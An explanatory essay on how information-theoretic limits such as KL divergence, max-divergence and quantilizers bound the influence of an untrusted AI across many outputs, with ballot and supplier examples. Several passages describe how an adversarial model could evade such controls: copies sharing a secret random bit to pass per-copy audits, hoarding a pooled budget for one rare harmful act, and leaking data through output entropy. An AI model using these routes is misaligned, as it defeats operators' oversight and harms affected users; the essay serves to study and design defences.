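# How small, limited biases add up across millions of AI outputs

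## What is being limited, and how the limits are measured

People sometimes want help from an AI system whose aims they cannot check. One family of safeguards keeps the probability of each output close to the probability that a trusted source, such as a person or a vetted model, would give it. The departure on any single output can be tiny, but departures add up over the millions of outputs a deployed system produces. An adversary that tilts every output slightly toward one goal can therefore gain a large influence over that goal. Information theory describes how the departures add up, and most of its rules for this take only a few lines to derive.

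### Two answers and a million

Suppose an adviser may want to mislead the person it advises. If the question has two possible answers, the person can toss a coin and be right half the time without trusting the adviser. But if there are a million possible actions and only one works, a random pick has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, so the person has to depend on whoever proposes the action.

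An adversary's leverage is how far it can raise the probability of an event, or the size of a total, above what the trusted source alone would have produced. An adversary in full control can double the probability of the outcome it wants when there are two equally likely answers, and multiply it by a million when there are a million equally likely actions.

Safety researchers have long used short lists of possible answers as a defence against manipulation. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) warn that most Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. A low-bandwidth Oracle has to choose its answer from a small list. The forum post *Contest* explains that this limits manipulation because so few answers are available. It also limits usefulness, since users can't get a computer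 program or a research plan from a list of five options.

The economics paper *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a decision-maker whose adviser is honest with a known probability and otherwise sends whatever message does the most harm. When the truth has only two possible values, the adviser is worth consulting only if they are more likely than not to be honest. With many possible values, the required probability of honesty can fall as low as one divided by the number of values, because the decision-maker's own guess is so poor. The best policy is to take moderate advice at face value and treat extreme advice as if it lay on the edge of a "trust region", which limits how far any one recommendation can change the decision-maker's behaviour.

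"Adversary" covers three situations here. The model may have acquired an aim of its own in training. An outsider may have tampered with it, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. (Repair methods for such models use the same mathematics. *Patcher* (2026) limits a divergence summed over the tokens of a response, which are the word fragments a language model emits one at a time.) Or the operator may tilt the system on purpose, say toward its own products. The bounds below apply in all three situations because they hold for every possible behaviour within the limit. Their protection still depends on who enforces the limit, since an operator who can switch it off is not constrained by it. The limit also gives no protection if the reference has been tampered with.

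*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the usual reason to plan for the worst behaviour, even though most misbehaviour is probably clumsy. If ten clever people search an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, the AI will probably come up with one that they miss. A limit on probabilities does not require anyone to spot the trick.

The remedy is to let the untrusted system choose from a large set of outputs while keeping its probabilities near those of the trusted source, which are called the reference distribution. Developers of language models already do something similar. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe how the leading models of the time were trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive base model. Setting such a limit requires a definition of "near".

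### Four measures

Suppose a purchasing assistant recommends one of four suppliers. Q is the reference's probabilities of recommending each supplier, and P is the system's. Compared with the reference, the system has moved a tenth of its recommendations from supplier A to supplier D.

| Supplier | Reference Q | System P | Log-ratio ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.288 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
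| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.693 |

**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the log-ratio over the outputs that the system produces:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

For the assistant, this is 0.30 × (−0.288) + 0.20 × 0.693, or about 0.052 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on which distribution is the reference. A system that always answers "heads" has a divergence of 0.69 nats from a fair coin. If the reference always answers "heads" and the system behaves like a fair coin, the divergence is infinite, because the system sometimes answers "tails" and the reference never does.

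**Max-divergence** is the largest log-ratio over all the outputs, which here is supplier D's, at 0.693 nats. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) places both measures in one family and shows that KL divergence never exceeds max-divergence. The gap between them can be very large. Suppose the reference performs an act with probability one in a trillion and the system performs it with probability one in a thousand, a billionfold increase, while everything else keeps its proportions. The max-divergence is then 20.7 nats, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, because the act's log-ratio enters the average with a weight of one thousandth.

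**Surprisal** is defined for an event rather than a pair of distributions, as minus the logarithm of the event's probability under the reference. A recommendation of supplier D has a surprisal of −ln 0.10, or 2.3 nats, while a one-in-a-million event has 13.8 nats and a one-in-a-trillion event has 27.6. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training, proves that if a system's outputs always fall within an event, its KL divergence from the reference is at least the event's surprisal, and exactly equal to it when the system keeps the reference's proportions inside the event. An assistant that always recommends D therefore has a KL divergence of exactly 2.3 nats, and by van Erven and Harremoës' calculation its max-divergence is also 2.3 nats.

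**Entropy** is the average unpredictability of an output, −Σ P(y) ln P(y), and measuring it requires no reference. It limits how much information the output can carry. The assistant's entropy is 1.37 nats, just under the maximum of ln 4, or 1.39, for four options. The maximum is 0.69 nats for two options and 13.8 for a million. Caps on entropy suit cases where someone might use outputs to smuggle out information, such as stolen data, and no reference is available. When the reference picks uniformly among N options, entropy equals ln N minus the KL divergence. The coin-flip argument can then be restated in nats, since forcing one particular answer requires a KL divergence of 0.69 with two options and 13.8 with a million.

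### What a limit guarantees for one output

Max-divergence gives the cleaner guarantee. If it is at most k, then P(y) ≤ e^k · Q(y) for every output y. Adding this up over all the outputs that make up an event E gives

P(E) ≤ e^k · Q(E).

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) prove the rule this way in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, but they write the factor as 2^k because they count in bits. Their reference model is trained without access to a given copyrighted work, and the event they consider is an output that closely resembles that work. A limit of 0.1 nats raises the probability of any event by at most about 10.5 percent of its former value. Under a limit of 1 nat, an event with a one-in-a-million probability stays below three in a million.

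KL divergence limits only an average, and its guarantee is weaker. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive it in two steps. Sort the outputs into two bins, inside the event and outside it, and let p and q be the event's probabilities under the system and the reference. Merging outputs can only reduce the divergence, so the divergence between the two-bin distributions is still at most k:

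p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ k.

The left side is at least p ln(1/q) − ln 2, because p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) never falls below −ln 2. Hence

p ≤ (k + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

For a one-in-a-million event and a KL limit of 1 nat, the formula gives a slightly loose bound of 12 percent. Solving the two-bin inequality exactly gives 9.5 percent, which an adversary can reach. A max-divergence limit of 1 nat would keep the same event below three in a million.

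The derivation extends to a choice among N answers. If there is one version of the system for each answer, each aiming at its own answer and staying within k nats of a shared reference, their average success rate is at most (k + ln 2)/ln N. With k = 1 and a million answers, that is again 12 percent. With k = 1 and two answers, the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. No tighter bound is possible in that case, because 0.69 nats are enough to force either outcome of a fair coin.

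Vyas and colleagues show that KL divergence gives a better bound if the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average. The bound then looks like the one for max-divergence, with a slightly larger exponent and a small added term for the rare exceptions. This assumption excludes the billionfold increase described above, where the log-ratio is near zero for almost all outputs but jumps to 20.7 once in a thousand. An adversary has every reason to behave like that, so the assumption needs checking before anyone relies on it.

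For common events, a different bound is more useful. Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës also cover, limits the change in any event's probability to the square root of k/2. At 0.02 nats the change is at most ten percentage points, so an answer that the reference gives half the time can rise to at most 60 percent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the inequality to how often a judge gives a model's responses a certain label. According to the paper, the bound does not carry over to plain chat, because the model's developers computed the KL penalty under a different prompt setting and did not limit the divergence in plain chat.

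Despite the weaknesses of KL divergence, Cohen and colleagues find that total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of events by subtraction, is a much worse measure. A limit of 0.001 on total variation distance lets a system use one output in a thousand for an act that the trusted source would never perform, while the KL divergence of such a system is infinite. Cohen and colleagues also say that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. That holds when the limit is small compared with the outcome's surprisal, but surprisal grows slowly as outcomes become rarer, and making an event a million times rarer adds only 13.8 nats.

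### The chain rule

Let the system produce two outputs, y₁ and then y₂. The probability of the pair is the probability of y₁ times the probability of y₂ given y₁, under the system and under the reference alike. A logarithm turns products into sums, so the log-ratio of the pair splits:

ln( P(y₁, y₂)/Q(y₁, y₂) ) = ln( P(y₁)/Q(y₁) ) + ln( P(y₂ | y₁)/Q(y₂ | y₁) ).

Averaging both sides over what the system produces gives the chain rule:

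KL(pair) = KL(first output) + average over y₁ of KL(second output given y₁).

If the purchasing assistant makes two independent recommendations with the tilt in the table, the total is 0.052 + 0.052, or about 0.105 nats. Suppose instead that it tilts the first recommendation in the same way, then always recommends D again if the first was D and otherwise leaves the second untilted. Repeating D adds 2.3 nats but happens only one time in five, so the second term is 0.46 and the total is 0.51. The second recommendation counts as 0.46 nats under a cap on the average, but as the full 2.3 under a cap that must hold after every possible history.

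The same step applies to each of n outputs. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* write the probability of the whole sequence as a product of conditional probabilities, which gives a sum of n terms, one for each output given all the earlier ones. If each term is at most k nats, the sum is at most nk nats. This bound is tight. The chain rule is an equality, so a system that uses the full k nats on every output reaches exactly nk.

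Max-divergence accumulates in a similar way, except that the worst case over earlier outputs replaces the average. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) states this difference for the wider family of Rényi divergences. Each output can multiply an event's probability by at most e^k, so n outputs can multiply it by at most e^(nk). If k is 0.001 nats, one output can raise the probability by about 0.1% of its former value. Over a million outputs, the limit grows to 1,000 nats, which allows a factor of e^1000, a number with 435 digits. The limit on the whole sequence therefore provides no constraint on how likely an event can become if its original probability was above e^-1000. How much influence an adversary can gain from this total depends on its goal.

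The post *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* makes the same point about top-fraction sampling: a hundred actions at the 99th percentile do not make a 99th-percentile plan. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about this kind of sampling.

Users' replies and other reactions between outputs add nothing to the sum as long as people respond in the same way to the same words, whoever produced them. The replies then have the same conditional probability under P and Q, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The total also limits the divergence in anything that depends only on the outputs and these replies, such as a vote count or a market price, because processing data cannot increase divergence. Cohen and colleagues also interpret the sum as the expected amount of evidence, for someone who knows both sets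 of probabilities, that the system and not the reference was acting. An auditor with complete records could therefore, in principle, collect an expected amount of evidence equal to the total divergence the adversary uses across the deployment.

An auditor who looks at one output at a time may detect no bias. Suppose a million copies of a system share a secret random bit that determines whether they all answer "yes" or all answer "no". Each copy, viewed alone, has zero divergence from a fair coin. The joint divergence from independent fair coins is 999,999 × ln 2, or about 693,000 nats, because once the first answer is known, every later one is certain. The MIT notes state that when the reference treats outputs as independent, divergences measured separately can add up to less than the joint divergence, but never to more. A limiter that reads the probabilities inside each copy would detect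 that its answer had become certain, but a statistical test on any single copy's answers would not.

Under the chain rule for entropy, the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies of its outputs, each given the earlier ones. Measuring each output's entropy separately can overstate this total but not understate it, because knowing the earlier outputs cannot raise the average unpredictability of the next. If each output carries at most h nats, n outputs carry at most nh. A system's answers to a million yes-or-no questions can thus carry up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, at one bit each.

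### Per output, per conversation, per deployment

A limit must specify what it covers. A per-output limit caps the divergence or entropy of one output, which may be a token, an answer or an action. A per-conversation limit caps the sum over one conversation with one user and resets for the next one. A deployment budget caps the sum over all of a system's outputs, across all users and copies.

Extending a limit from single tokens to a whole response is already routine. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) keeps a capable language model near a safer one by limiting the KL divergence at each token. By the chain rule, a limit of k nats per token guarantees a limit of kT nats for a response of at most T tokens. Vyas and colleagues likewise set their limit for each prompt. The response is a sensible unit for copyright because a model that reproduces a page of a novel does so within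 one response, and other users' conversations add nothing to that copy.

Other harms build up across conversations. With a limit of 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response can use up to 5 nats and a conversation of ten such responses up to 50, which is more than the surprisal of a one-in-a-trillion event. A million of these conversations can use 50 million nats while each stays within its own limit. If the whole deployment were instead limited to 10 nats, shared equally among the same conversations, each would get 0.00001 nats, and the system would do little more than copy the reference. Someone would also have to keep a running total across every copy and every user, including copies that run at the same time and have no access to each other's totals.

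## A million yes-or-no answers, each slightly biased

Suppose a million voters each ask the same assistant whether to vote for a local ballot measure, and all of them follow its advice. The trusted reference would answer "yes" to each voter with probability 0.5, independently of the others. An adversary wants the measure to pass and raises the probability to 0.501.

The KL divergence of one answer is then

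0.501 × ln(0.501/0.5) + 0.499 × ln(0.499/0.5) ≈ 0.001001 − 0.000999 = 0.000002 nats.

By the chain rule, the total KL divergence for a million such answers is 2 nats. The expected number of "yes" votes rises from 500,000 to 501,000. Chance alone gives this number a standard deviation of 500, the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5. The extra 1,000 votes are therefore two standard deviations, and "yes" wins the majority about 97.7% of the time instead of 50%.

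The tilt changes the advice for one voter in a thousand, so nobody notices it in a single conversation. An auditor who collects 10,000 answers should expect ten extra "yes" answers against a standard deviation of 50, which is very weak evidence of tampering. All million answers provide an expected 2 nats of evidence, which typically multiplies the odds of tampering by about seven. Detecting the tilt takes roughly as many answers as swinging the vote.

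### The square-root rule

A small tilt adds very little KL divergence because the divergence grows with the square of the tilt. Moving a fair coin's probability by a small amount δ adds about 2δ² nats, so half the tilt adds a quarter as much. The adversary's 1,000 extra votes require a total of 2 nats when it spreads the tilt over a million people. It could also get them by answering "yes" to each of only 2,000 people, but that would require 0.69 nats per person, or 1,386 nats in total.

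If the adversary shares a total of K nats equally among n answers, then 2δ² = K/n, which gives δ = √(K/(2n)). The total shift is

extra "yes" answers = nδ = √(nK/2).

No division of the budget does better than an equal one. By Pinsker's inequality, spending k nats on an answer can shift its probability by at most √(k/2). This bound grows more slowly as k increases, so moving nats from one answer to another, starting from an equal split, lowers the first answer's bound by more than it raises the second's.

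| Number of answers | Extra "yes" with 0.000002 nats per answer | Extra "yes" with 2 nats for the whole deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 (0.2 standard deviations) | 100 (2 standard deviations) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (2) | 1,000 (2) |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 (20) | 10,000 (2) |

With a per-output limit, the adversary gains more control over the majority as the system answers more people. A deployment budget prevents this because the shift stays at √(2K) standard deviations however many answers there are. But the number of extra "yes" answers still grows. If each one leads to the sale of a $50 warranty that the buyer doesn't need, a budget of 2 nats allows $50,000 of harm over a million conversations and $5 million over ten billion. To keep the harm fixed, the operator would have to shrink the total budget as the number of answers grows.

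The rule extends beyond coin flips. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that K nats can raise the average of a score by at most √(2 × variance × K), provided that extreme scores are about as rare under the reference as in a bell curve. The number of heads in n fair coin flips has variance n/4, which gives √(nK/2) again. When large values are more common, the bound gains a term proportional to K. For a loss that averages $1 and whose probability falls off exponentially, 2 nats can raise the average by up to $4, of which $2 comes from the extra term. An adversary can therefore cause a larger average loss with the same number of nats when single outputs occasionally have large stakes.

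*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the upper bound with an exact formula. The best way to raise a score under a KL penalty is to multiply each output's reference probability by e^(score/λ), where λ is the penalty per nat, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The gain equals λ times the sum of the two KL divergences, from system to reference and from reference to system. In the ballot example, λ is 250 votes per nat and both divergences are 2 nats, so the gain is 250 × 4, or 1,000 votes. The tilt to 0.501 is therefore the best possible strategy for adding votes under this penalty. For very large budgets, the square-root rule overstates the possible gain. Making all million answers "yes" takes 693,000 nats and adds 500,000 votes, while the rule gives a limit of 589,000.

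An adversary can get close to this limit by drawing N samples and keeping the one with the highest score. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested training methods on a safety task and a summarization task, this method came close to the best possible gain, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. Mroueh shows that the method's KL divergence from the reference is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is about 2 nats for N = 19. For the ballot, the adversary would draw 19 complete sets of a million answers from the unmodified reference and use the set with the most "yes" answers, which would yield about 920 extra votes on average.

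The argument so far assumes an evenly split reference. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) calculates how many nats it takes to bring a yes-or-no recommendation back to even odds. Park worries about the opposite problem, that an AI vendor's training leaves a business customer too little room to change the system's advice, but the arithmetic is the same. It takes 0.51 nats if the system starts at 90% for one option, 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. Overturning the majority among a million answers that each start at 90% would therefore take around 510,000 nats. Small budgets are dangerous on close questions, which are common in elections and purchases.

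### Sums, rare events and saved allowance

The same 2 nats have a different effect when the adversary wants one rare act. Suppose one of the million answers gives it the chance to do something the reference would do with probability one in a billion. By the two-bin inequality, a KL budget of 2 nats allows the act with a probability of at most about 11%. A max-divergence budget of 2 nats allows at most e² times the reference's probability, or about seven in a billion.

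It also matters whether the system can pool its budget or has to stay within an equal share on every answer:

| Limit on a million answers | Extra "yes" answers, at most | Probability of the one-in-a-billion act, at most |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, 2 nats pooled | 1,000 | 11% |
| KL divergence, 0.000002 nats on each | 1,000 | 4 in ten million |
| Max-divergence, 2 nats pooled | 800 | 7 in a billion |
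| Max-divergence, 0.000002 nats on each | 1 | 1 in a billion |

With a pooled KL budget, the adversary can copy the reference exactly on 999,999 answers, which uses none of the budget, and then use all of it on the one answer that matters. A cap on each answer prevents this, because unused allowance from one answer does not carry over to the next.

But the cap has to hold after every possible history. If it limits only the average over histories, a system that waits for a one-in-a-million opportunity can diverge from the reference by 2 nats when the opportunity comes and still average 0.000002 nats. A cap on each answer also helps much less when there are many chances to commit the act. If the reference has a one-in-a-billion chance of committing the act in each of the million answers, it has a 0.1% chance of committing it at least once. A system at the KL cap on every answer can raise this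 to about 33%.

Saving budget for later answers also helps an adversary that only wants "yes" to win the vote. Tilting every answer to 0.501 adds the most votes, but an adversary with a pooled budget can guarantee a majority with only 0.69 nats, the surprisal of an event with a reference probability of about one half. It keeps a running count and tilts each answer according to how much one more "yes" would raise the chance of a majority. The first answer gets a probability of about 0.5004. If the count is nearly tied at the end, the last few voters almost always hear "yes". A KL cap of 0.000002 nats on each answer rules out these late corrections, and the chance of a majority falls back to 97.7%.

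The max-divergence rows show that a pooled budget stops the rare act but does little to limit the sum. The adversary can produce only the 13.5% of answer sequences with the most "yes" answers, each at e² times its reference probability. It then gains about 800 votes on average and wins every time.

If each answer has its own max-divergence cap of 0.000002 nats, however, no answer can have a "yes" probability above 0.500001, and the million answers together yield at most about one extra "yes" on average. In general, splitting a max-divergence total of K nats equally among the answers allows at most about K/2 extra "yes" answers, however many answers there are. Of the four limits, only this one caps additive harm in absolute terms.

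It is so strict because it assumes the worst case for every answer. In the original example, the log-ratio of the sequence in which all million answers are "yes" is 1,998 nats, compared with an average of 2. The composition theorems of differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals in published statistics, use the same gap between the worst case and the average. The drawback is that an honest system can't improve the answers by more than this either.

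### A proposal to limit impact

The LessWrong post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes a way to apply the KL limit. An operator runs a powerful but untrusted model alongside a weaker, trusted model that uses the same set of tokens. At each step, the operator mixes the two models' probabilities, giving the powerful model as much weight as a cap on divergence from the trusted model allows. Like any limit on divergence, the cap also limits the divergence in whatever happens afterwards.

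The proposal is meant to be more useful than confining an AI to a few bits of output. A doctor who asks which of two drugs to give needs only one bit of information. With a KL limit, the trusted model supplies the ordinary wording of the answer, and the untrusted model's influence can spread across a dozen tokens.

In a small sequence-prediction test, a confidently wrong trusted model kept the combined system's highest possible score well below the maximum. With an untrained trusted model, which made no confident predictions, the system could score close to the maximum. This fits Park's arithmetic, in which shifting a confident reference takes many nats.

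According to the post, the system's benefit may grow only with the square root of the allowed divergence, while the probability of a catastrophe can grow in direct proportion to it. The post treats this as bad news, which it is for anyone who wants to loosen the limit, but it also means that tightening the limit can reduce the risk by a larger factor than the benefit. Cutting the limit from 2 nats to 0.02 reduces the extra votes in the ballot example from 1,000 to 100, a factor of ten. It reduces the probability of the one-in-a-billion act from 11% to 0.15%, a factor of about 75.

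For many rounds of action, the proposal is to give each round an equal share of the total divergence. This works because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the shares add up. Another option in the post is to let the system choose how much divergence to use on each token, with the trusted model continuing alone once the total is used up. But the system could then save divergence for later, and according to the post, a system that can see whether it has already taken an unlikely action could plan accordingly. Equal shares avoid this problem, but someone must fix the number of rounds in advance. If the operator sets the share for a million rounds and then runs a hundred million, the total divergence will be a hundred times what the operator intended.

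A commenter objected that the limit barely discourages acts that the trusted model would almost never take. If the trusted model would stab someone with probability one in a trillion, making the stabbing certain takes only 27.6 nats. The calculation supports the objection, since under a limit of 2 nats, reducing the trusted model's probability of a single rare act from one in a billion to one in a trillion lowers the adversary's chance of it only from 11% to 8%.

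The commenter proposes instead letting the untrusted model choose freely among the trusted model's most likely actions, up to a cumulative probability of 98%. This rules out the least likely actions entirely, but it has three weaknesses.

- It does nothing about sums. Both "yes" and "no" are among the likely answers to an even question, so the system may answer "yes" to all million voters.
- Likely steps can add up to an unlikely whole. Thirty tokens in a row that each have probability one half pass the test, although the trusted model would produce that exact sequence only about once in a billion times.
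- The commenter reasons that an act to which the trusted model gives at most a 1% chance would be out of reach. But if the other 99% is spread over a thousand harmless phrasings, the harmful act is the single most likely action and stays on the list.

A cut-off of this kind is better as an addition to a KL limit than as a replacement for it.

### Answers that always agree

Equal shares add up to the intended total only if the operator measures each answer's divergence given the other answers. In the extreme case of the million copies that share a secret bit, each answer's individual divergence is zero, but the joint divergence is about 693,000 nats.

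An identity accounts for the difference. Let Pᵢ be the distribution of answer i on its own, and let the reference Q treat the answers as independent. The log-ratio of the whole sequence then splits in two:

ln( P(y₁, …, yₙ) / ΠQ(yᵢ) ) = Σ ln( Pᵢ(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ) ) + ln( P(y₁, …, yₙ) / ΠPᵢ(yᵢ) ).

Averaging over what the system produces gives

joint divergence = sum of the individual divergences + total correlation.

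Total correlation measures how far the answers depend on one another. It is zero when they are independent and positive otherwise. Cook (2025) proves the identity in *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* and checks it on draws without replacement. When three balls are drawn from an urn that holds two balls of each of three colours, each draw alone gives every colour a probability of one third, matching the reference. Yet the three draws together diverge from the reference by 0.17 nats, all of it from total correlation, because a colour becomes less likely once it has been drawn.

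Coordination can be much weaker than full agreement and still be useful. Suppose the secret bit only sets the probability that each copy answers "yes" to 0.501 or 0.499, the same for all copies. Averaged over the bit, each answer is exactly fair, and the joint divergence is at most 2 nats. But the vote still lands about two standard deviations to one side, so anyone who knows the bit can bet on the result and win 97.7% of the time.

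Whether an operator can catch this depends on who draws the random numbers. In one arrangement, the model only submits its probabilities, and trusted software draws the answer from them. The software can then measure each copy's divergence before it draws, even in the weaker version, where a copy submits 0.501 or 0.499. If the software uses fresh random numbers for every copy, the sum of the measured divergences, averaged over the secret bit, is never less than the joint divergence, even when copies run at the same time.

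If the model draws its own random answers, the operator has only the model's report of the probabilities it used. Every copy can report 0.5 and then take its answer from a shared list of random-looking numbers. The operator would see that the answers agree only by comparing them across copies. Trusted software can accidentally cause the same problem if it starts every copy from the same random seed, because two copies that both submit 0.5 then give the same answer. Some text watermarks deliberately link a model's random choices to a secret key.

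Copies of a model can pursue a shared goal without shared randomness. If a million copies each lean toward "yes" by 0.001, their answers are still statistically independent, with a total correlation of zero. Their individual divergences add up to the full 2 nats, so a deployment budget that sums these divergences would count this kind of bias correctly.

### Facebook's voting message

The best-known measurement of a tiny effect across a huge audience comes from Facebook. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a randomized experiment that Facebook ran on its adult American users on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a message that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a counter and pictures of up to six friends who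 had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

The researchers then compared the groups' turnout, using public voting records for 6.3 million of the users. Those who saw the message with friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw nothing, with a standard error of 0.17. The message without faces had no measurable effect.

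Bond and colleagues estimate that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. They counted only users whom they could match to a voting record, so their estimate is much lower than 0.39% of all 60 million users, which would be 234,000. Multiplying 0.39% by the 6.3 million matched users, then dividing by 40% because the records covered roughly that share of the country's registered voters, gives about 61,000. The standard error leaves a wide range around that figure, from about 9,000 to 110,000.

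The effect on each person was similar in kind to the one in the ballot example. If the users' turnout was close to the national figure of 37.8%, a rise of 0.39 points corresponds to a divergence of about 0.00003 nats in each person's behaviour. But the divergence in what Facebook showed its users was infinite relative to a feed without the message, because the control group never saw it. A KL limit on the feed would have blocked the message. The experiment is therefore evidence about how small effects on people add up, but it does not test whether a system that stays close to a trusted reference could have the same influence.

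Unlike coin flips, people influenced each other, so the total effect was larger than the sum of the direct effects. Each close friend who received the message made a user 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues attribute another 280,000 votes to this influence, more than four times the direct effect. In National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, the statistician Andrew Gelman was sceptical of effects this small. He compared their size to that of the effects of recent news and political advertisements, and warned that such findings might not replicate.

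A repeat during the 2012 presidential election partly answers him. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) compared about 14.5 million matched users assigned to see voting messages with 150,000 who were not. The raw difference in turnout, 0.17 percentage points, could have been due to chance. Adjusting for who had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the messages produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 more through close friends.

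They had expected a smaller effect per person, because campaigns already bombard people with appeals in a presidential election year and fewer non-voters are left to persuade. This saturation also works against an adversary, because the thousandth nudge to the same public may achieve less than the first. In 2012, though, the growth of Facebook's audience more than made up for the saturation.

News, weather and campaigns also move many voters at once. If 60 million people decided independently whether to vote, their turnout would have a standard deviation of only about 3,800 votes, and 60,000 extra votes would be 16 standard deviations. But US turnout rose by 0.6 percentage points between the midterm elections of 2006 and 2010, which is about 1.4 million people. To be confident of the result despite swings of that size, an adversary needs a much larger push than the square-root rule suggests.

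Extra turnout also doesn't favor either party by itself. Facebook showed the message to nearly everyone, so the new voters would have supported both parties. To tilt an election this way, someone would have to show the message mainly to one side's supporters. In a close race, a small number of extra votes might be enough. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

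No comparable measurement of a whole audience exists for AI systems, but experiments from early 2026 show that slanted outputs are common and influence readers. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users* found that AI-written summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases, with a bias toward positive framing that affected users' decisions. If all of those changes went in the same direction, the divergence would be at least 0.14 nats per summary by Pinsker's inequality, about 70,000 times the figure in the ballot example.

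Training can give a model a slant that no one intended. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events, not written to persuade, shifted readers' social and political opinions. The experiment had 1,912 participants, according to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. Warning people about the bias may not help much. In a study covered by The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026), about 2,500 people consulted an AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. They largely moved toward its position, even when the researchers had warned them that it was biased. Every copy of a model has the same slant from training, so the errors do not cancel out as more people use it.

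## Quantilizers used many times over

The strictest limit on the ballot assistant was a cap on the max-divergence of every answer. The best-known AI design with such a cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. Taylor was mainly concerned with badly specified goals. MIRI gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and causes a crash, because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

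### Drawing from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs a reference distribution over actions, a way to estimate each action's utility, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their reference probabilities add up to q. Then it picks one of these at random, weighted by their reference probabilities. When q = 1, it samples from the whole reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero reference probability.

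In the earlier purchasing assistant example, the reference distribution gives suppliers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose D has the highest expected utility, followed by C, B and A. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer keeps all of D's probability and half of C's, so it recommends each of them half the time. That is five times D's original probability and 2.5 times C's.

No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Actions above the cut-off get exactly Q(a)/q, and actions below it get zero. An action on the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is never more than Q(a)/q. The max-divergence from the reference is therefore at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1.

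The cost bound follows in one line. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility estimate leaves out. Nobody needs to know c, as long as it is never negative:

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (Q(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ Q(a) c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the reference's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a rule gives some action more than 1/q times its reference probability, and all the harm lies in that action, the expected harm exceeds the bound. A rule that meets the bound wherever the harm lies must therefore cap every action at 1/q times its reference probability. Quantilization gets the most expected utility under this cap by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

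In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates the bound in terms of performance. If the reference's hidden loss averages at most k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 improves this guarantee only if the expected score rises by more than 90k. Systems that maximize a weighted sum of score and similarity to the reference may have no such guarantee, because they can end up always taking the same action, and when the possible actions form a continuum, that action's hidden loss has no limit.

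LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. With a language model as the reference, though, the draw is easy to approximate: sample many responses, score them, and pick one at random from the top fraction. (Keeping the best of n drafts is a close relative.)

### The same draw, repeated

Suppose a quantilizer makes n choices, each with the same q. If each choice causes a separate harm and the harms add up, the total is at most 1/q times the reference's total, because each harm is at most 1/q times the reference's for that choice.

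This also applies when there are many chances to commit a disastrous act. In the earlier example, the reference had a 0.1% chance of committing the act at least once in a million answers. Applying a 0.1-quantilizer to every answer raises this to at most 1%. The KL cap allowed 33%, even though its limit of 0.000002 nats per answer sounds far stricter than the quantilizer's 2.3.

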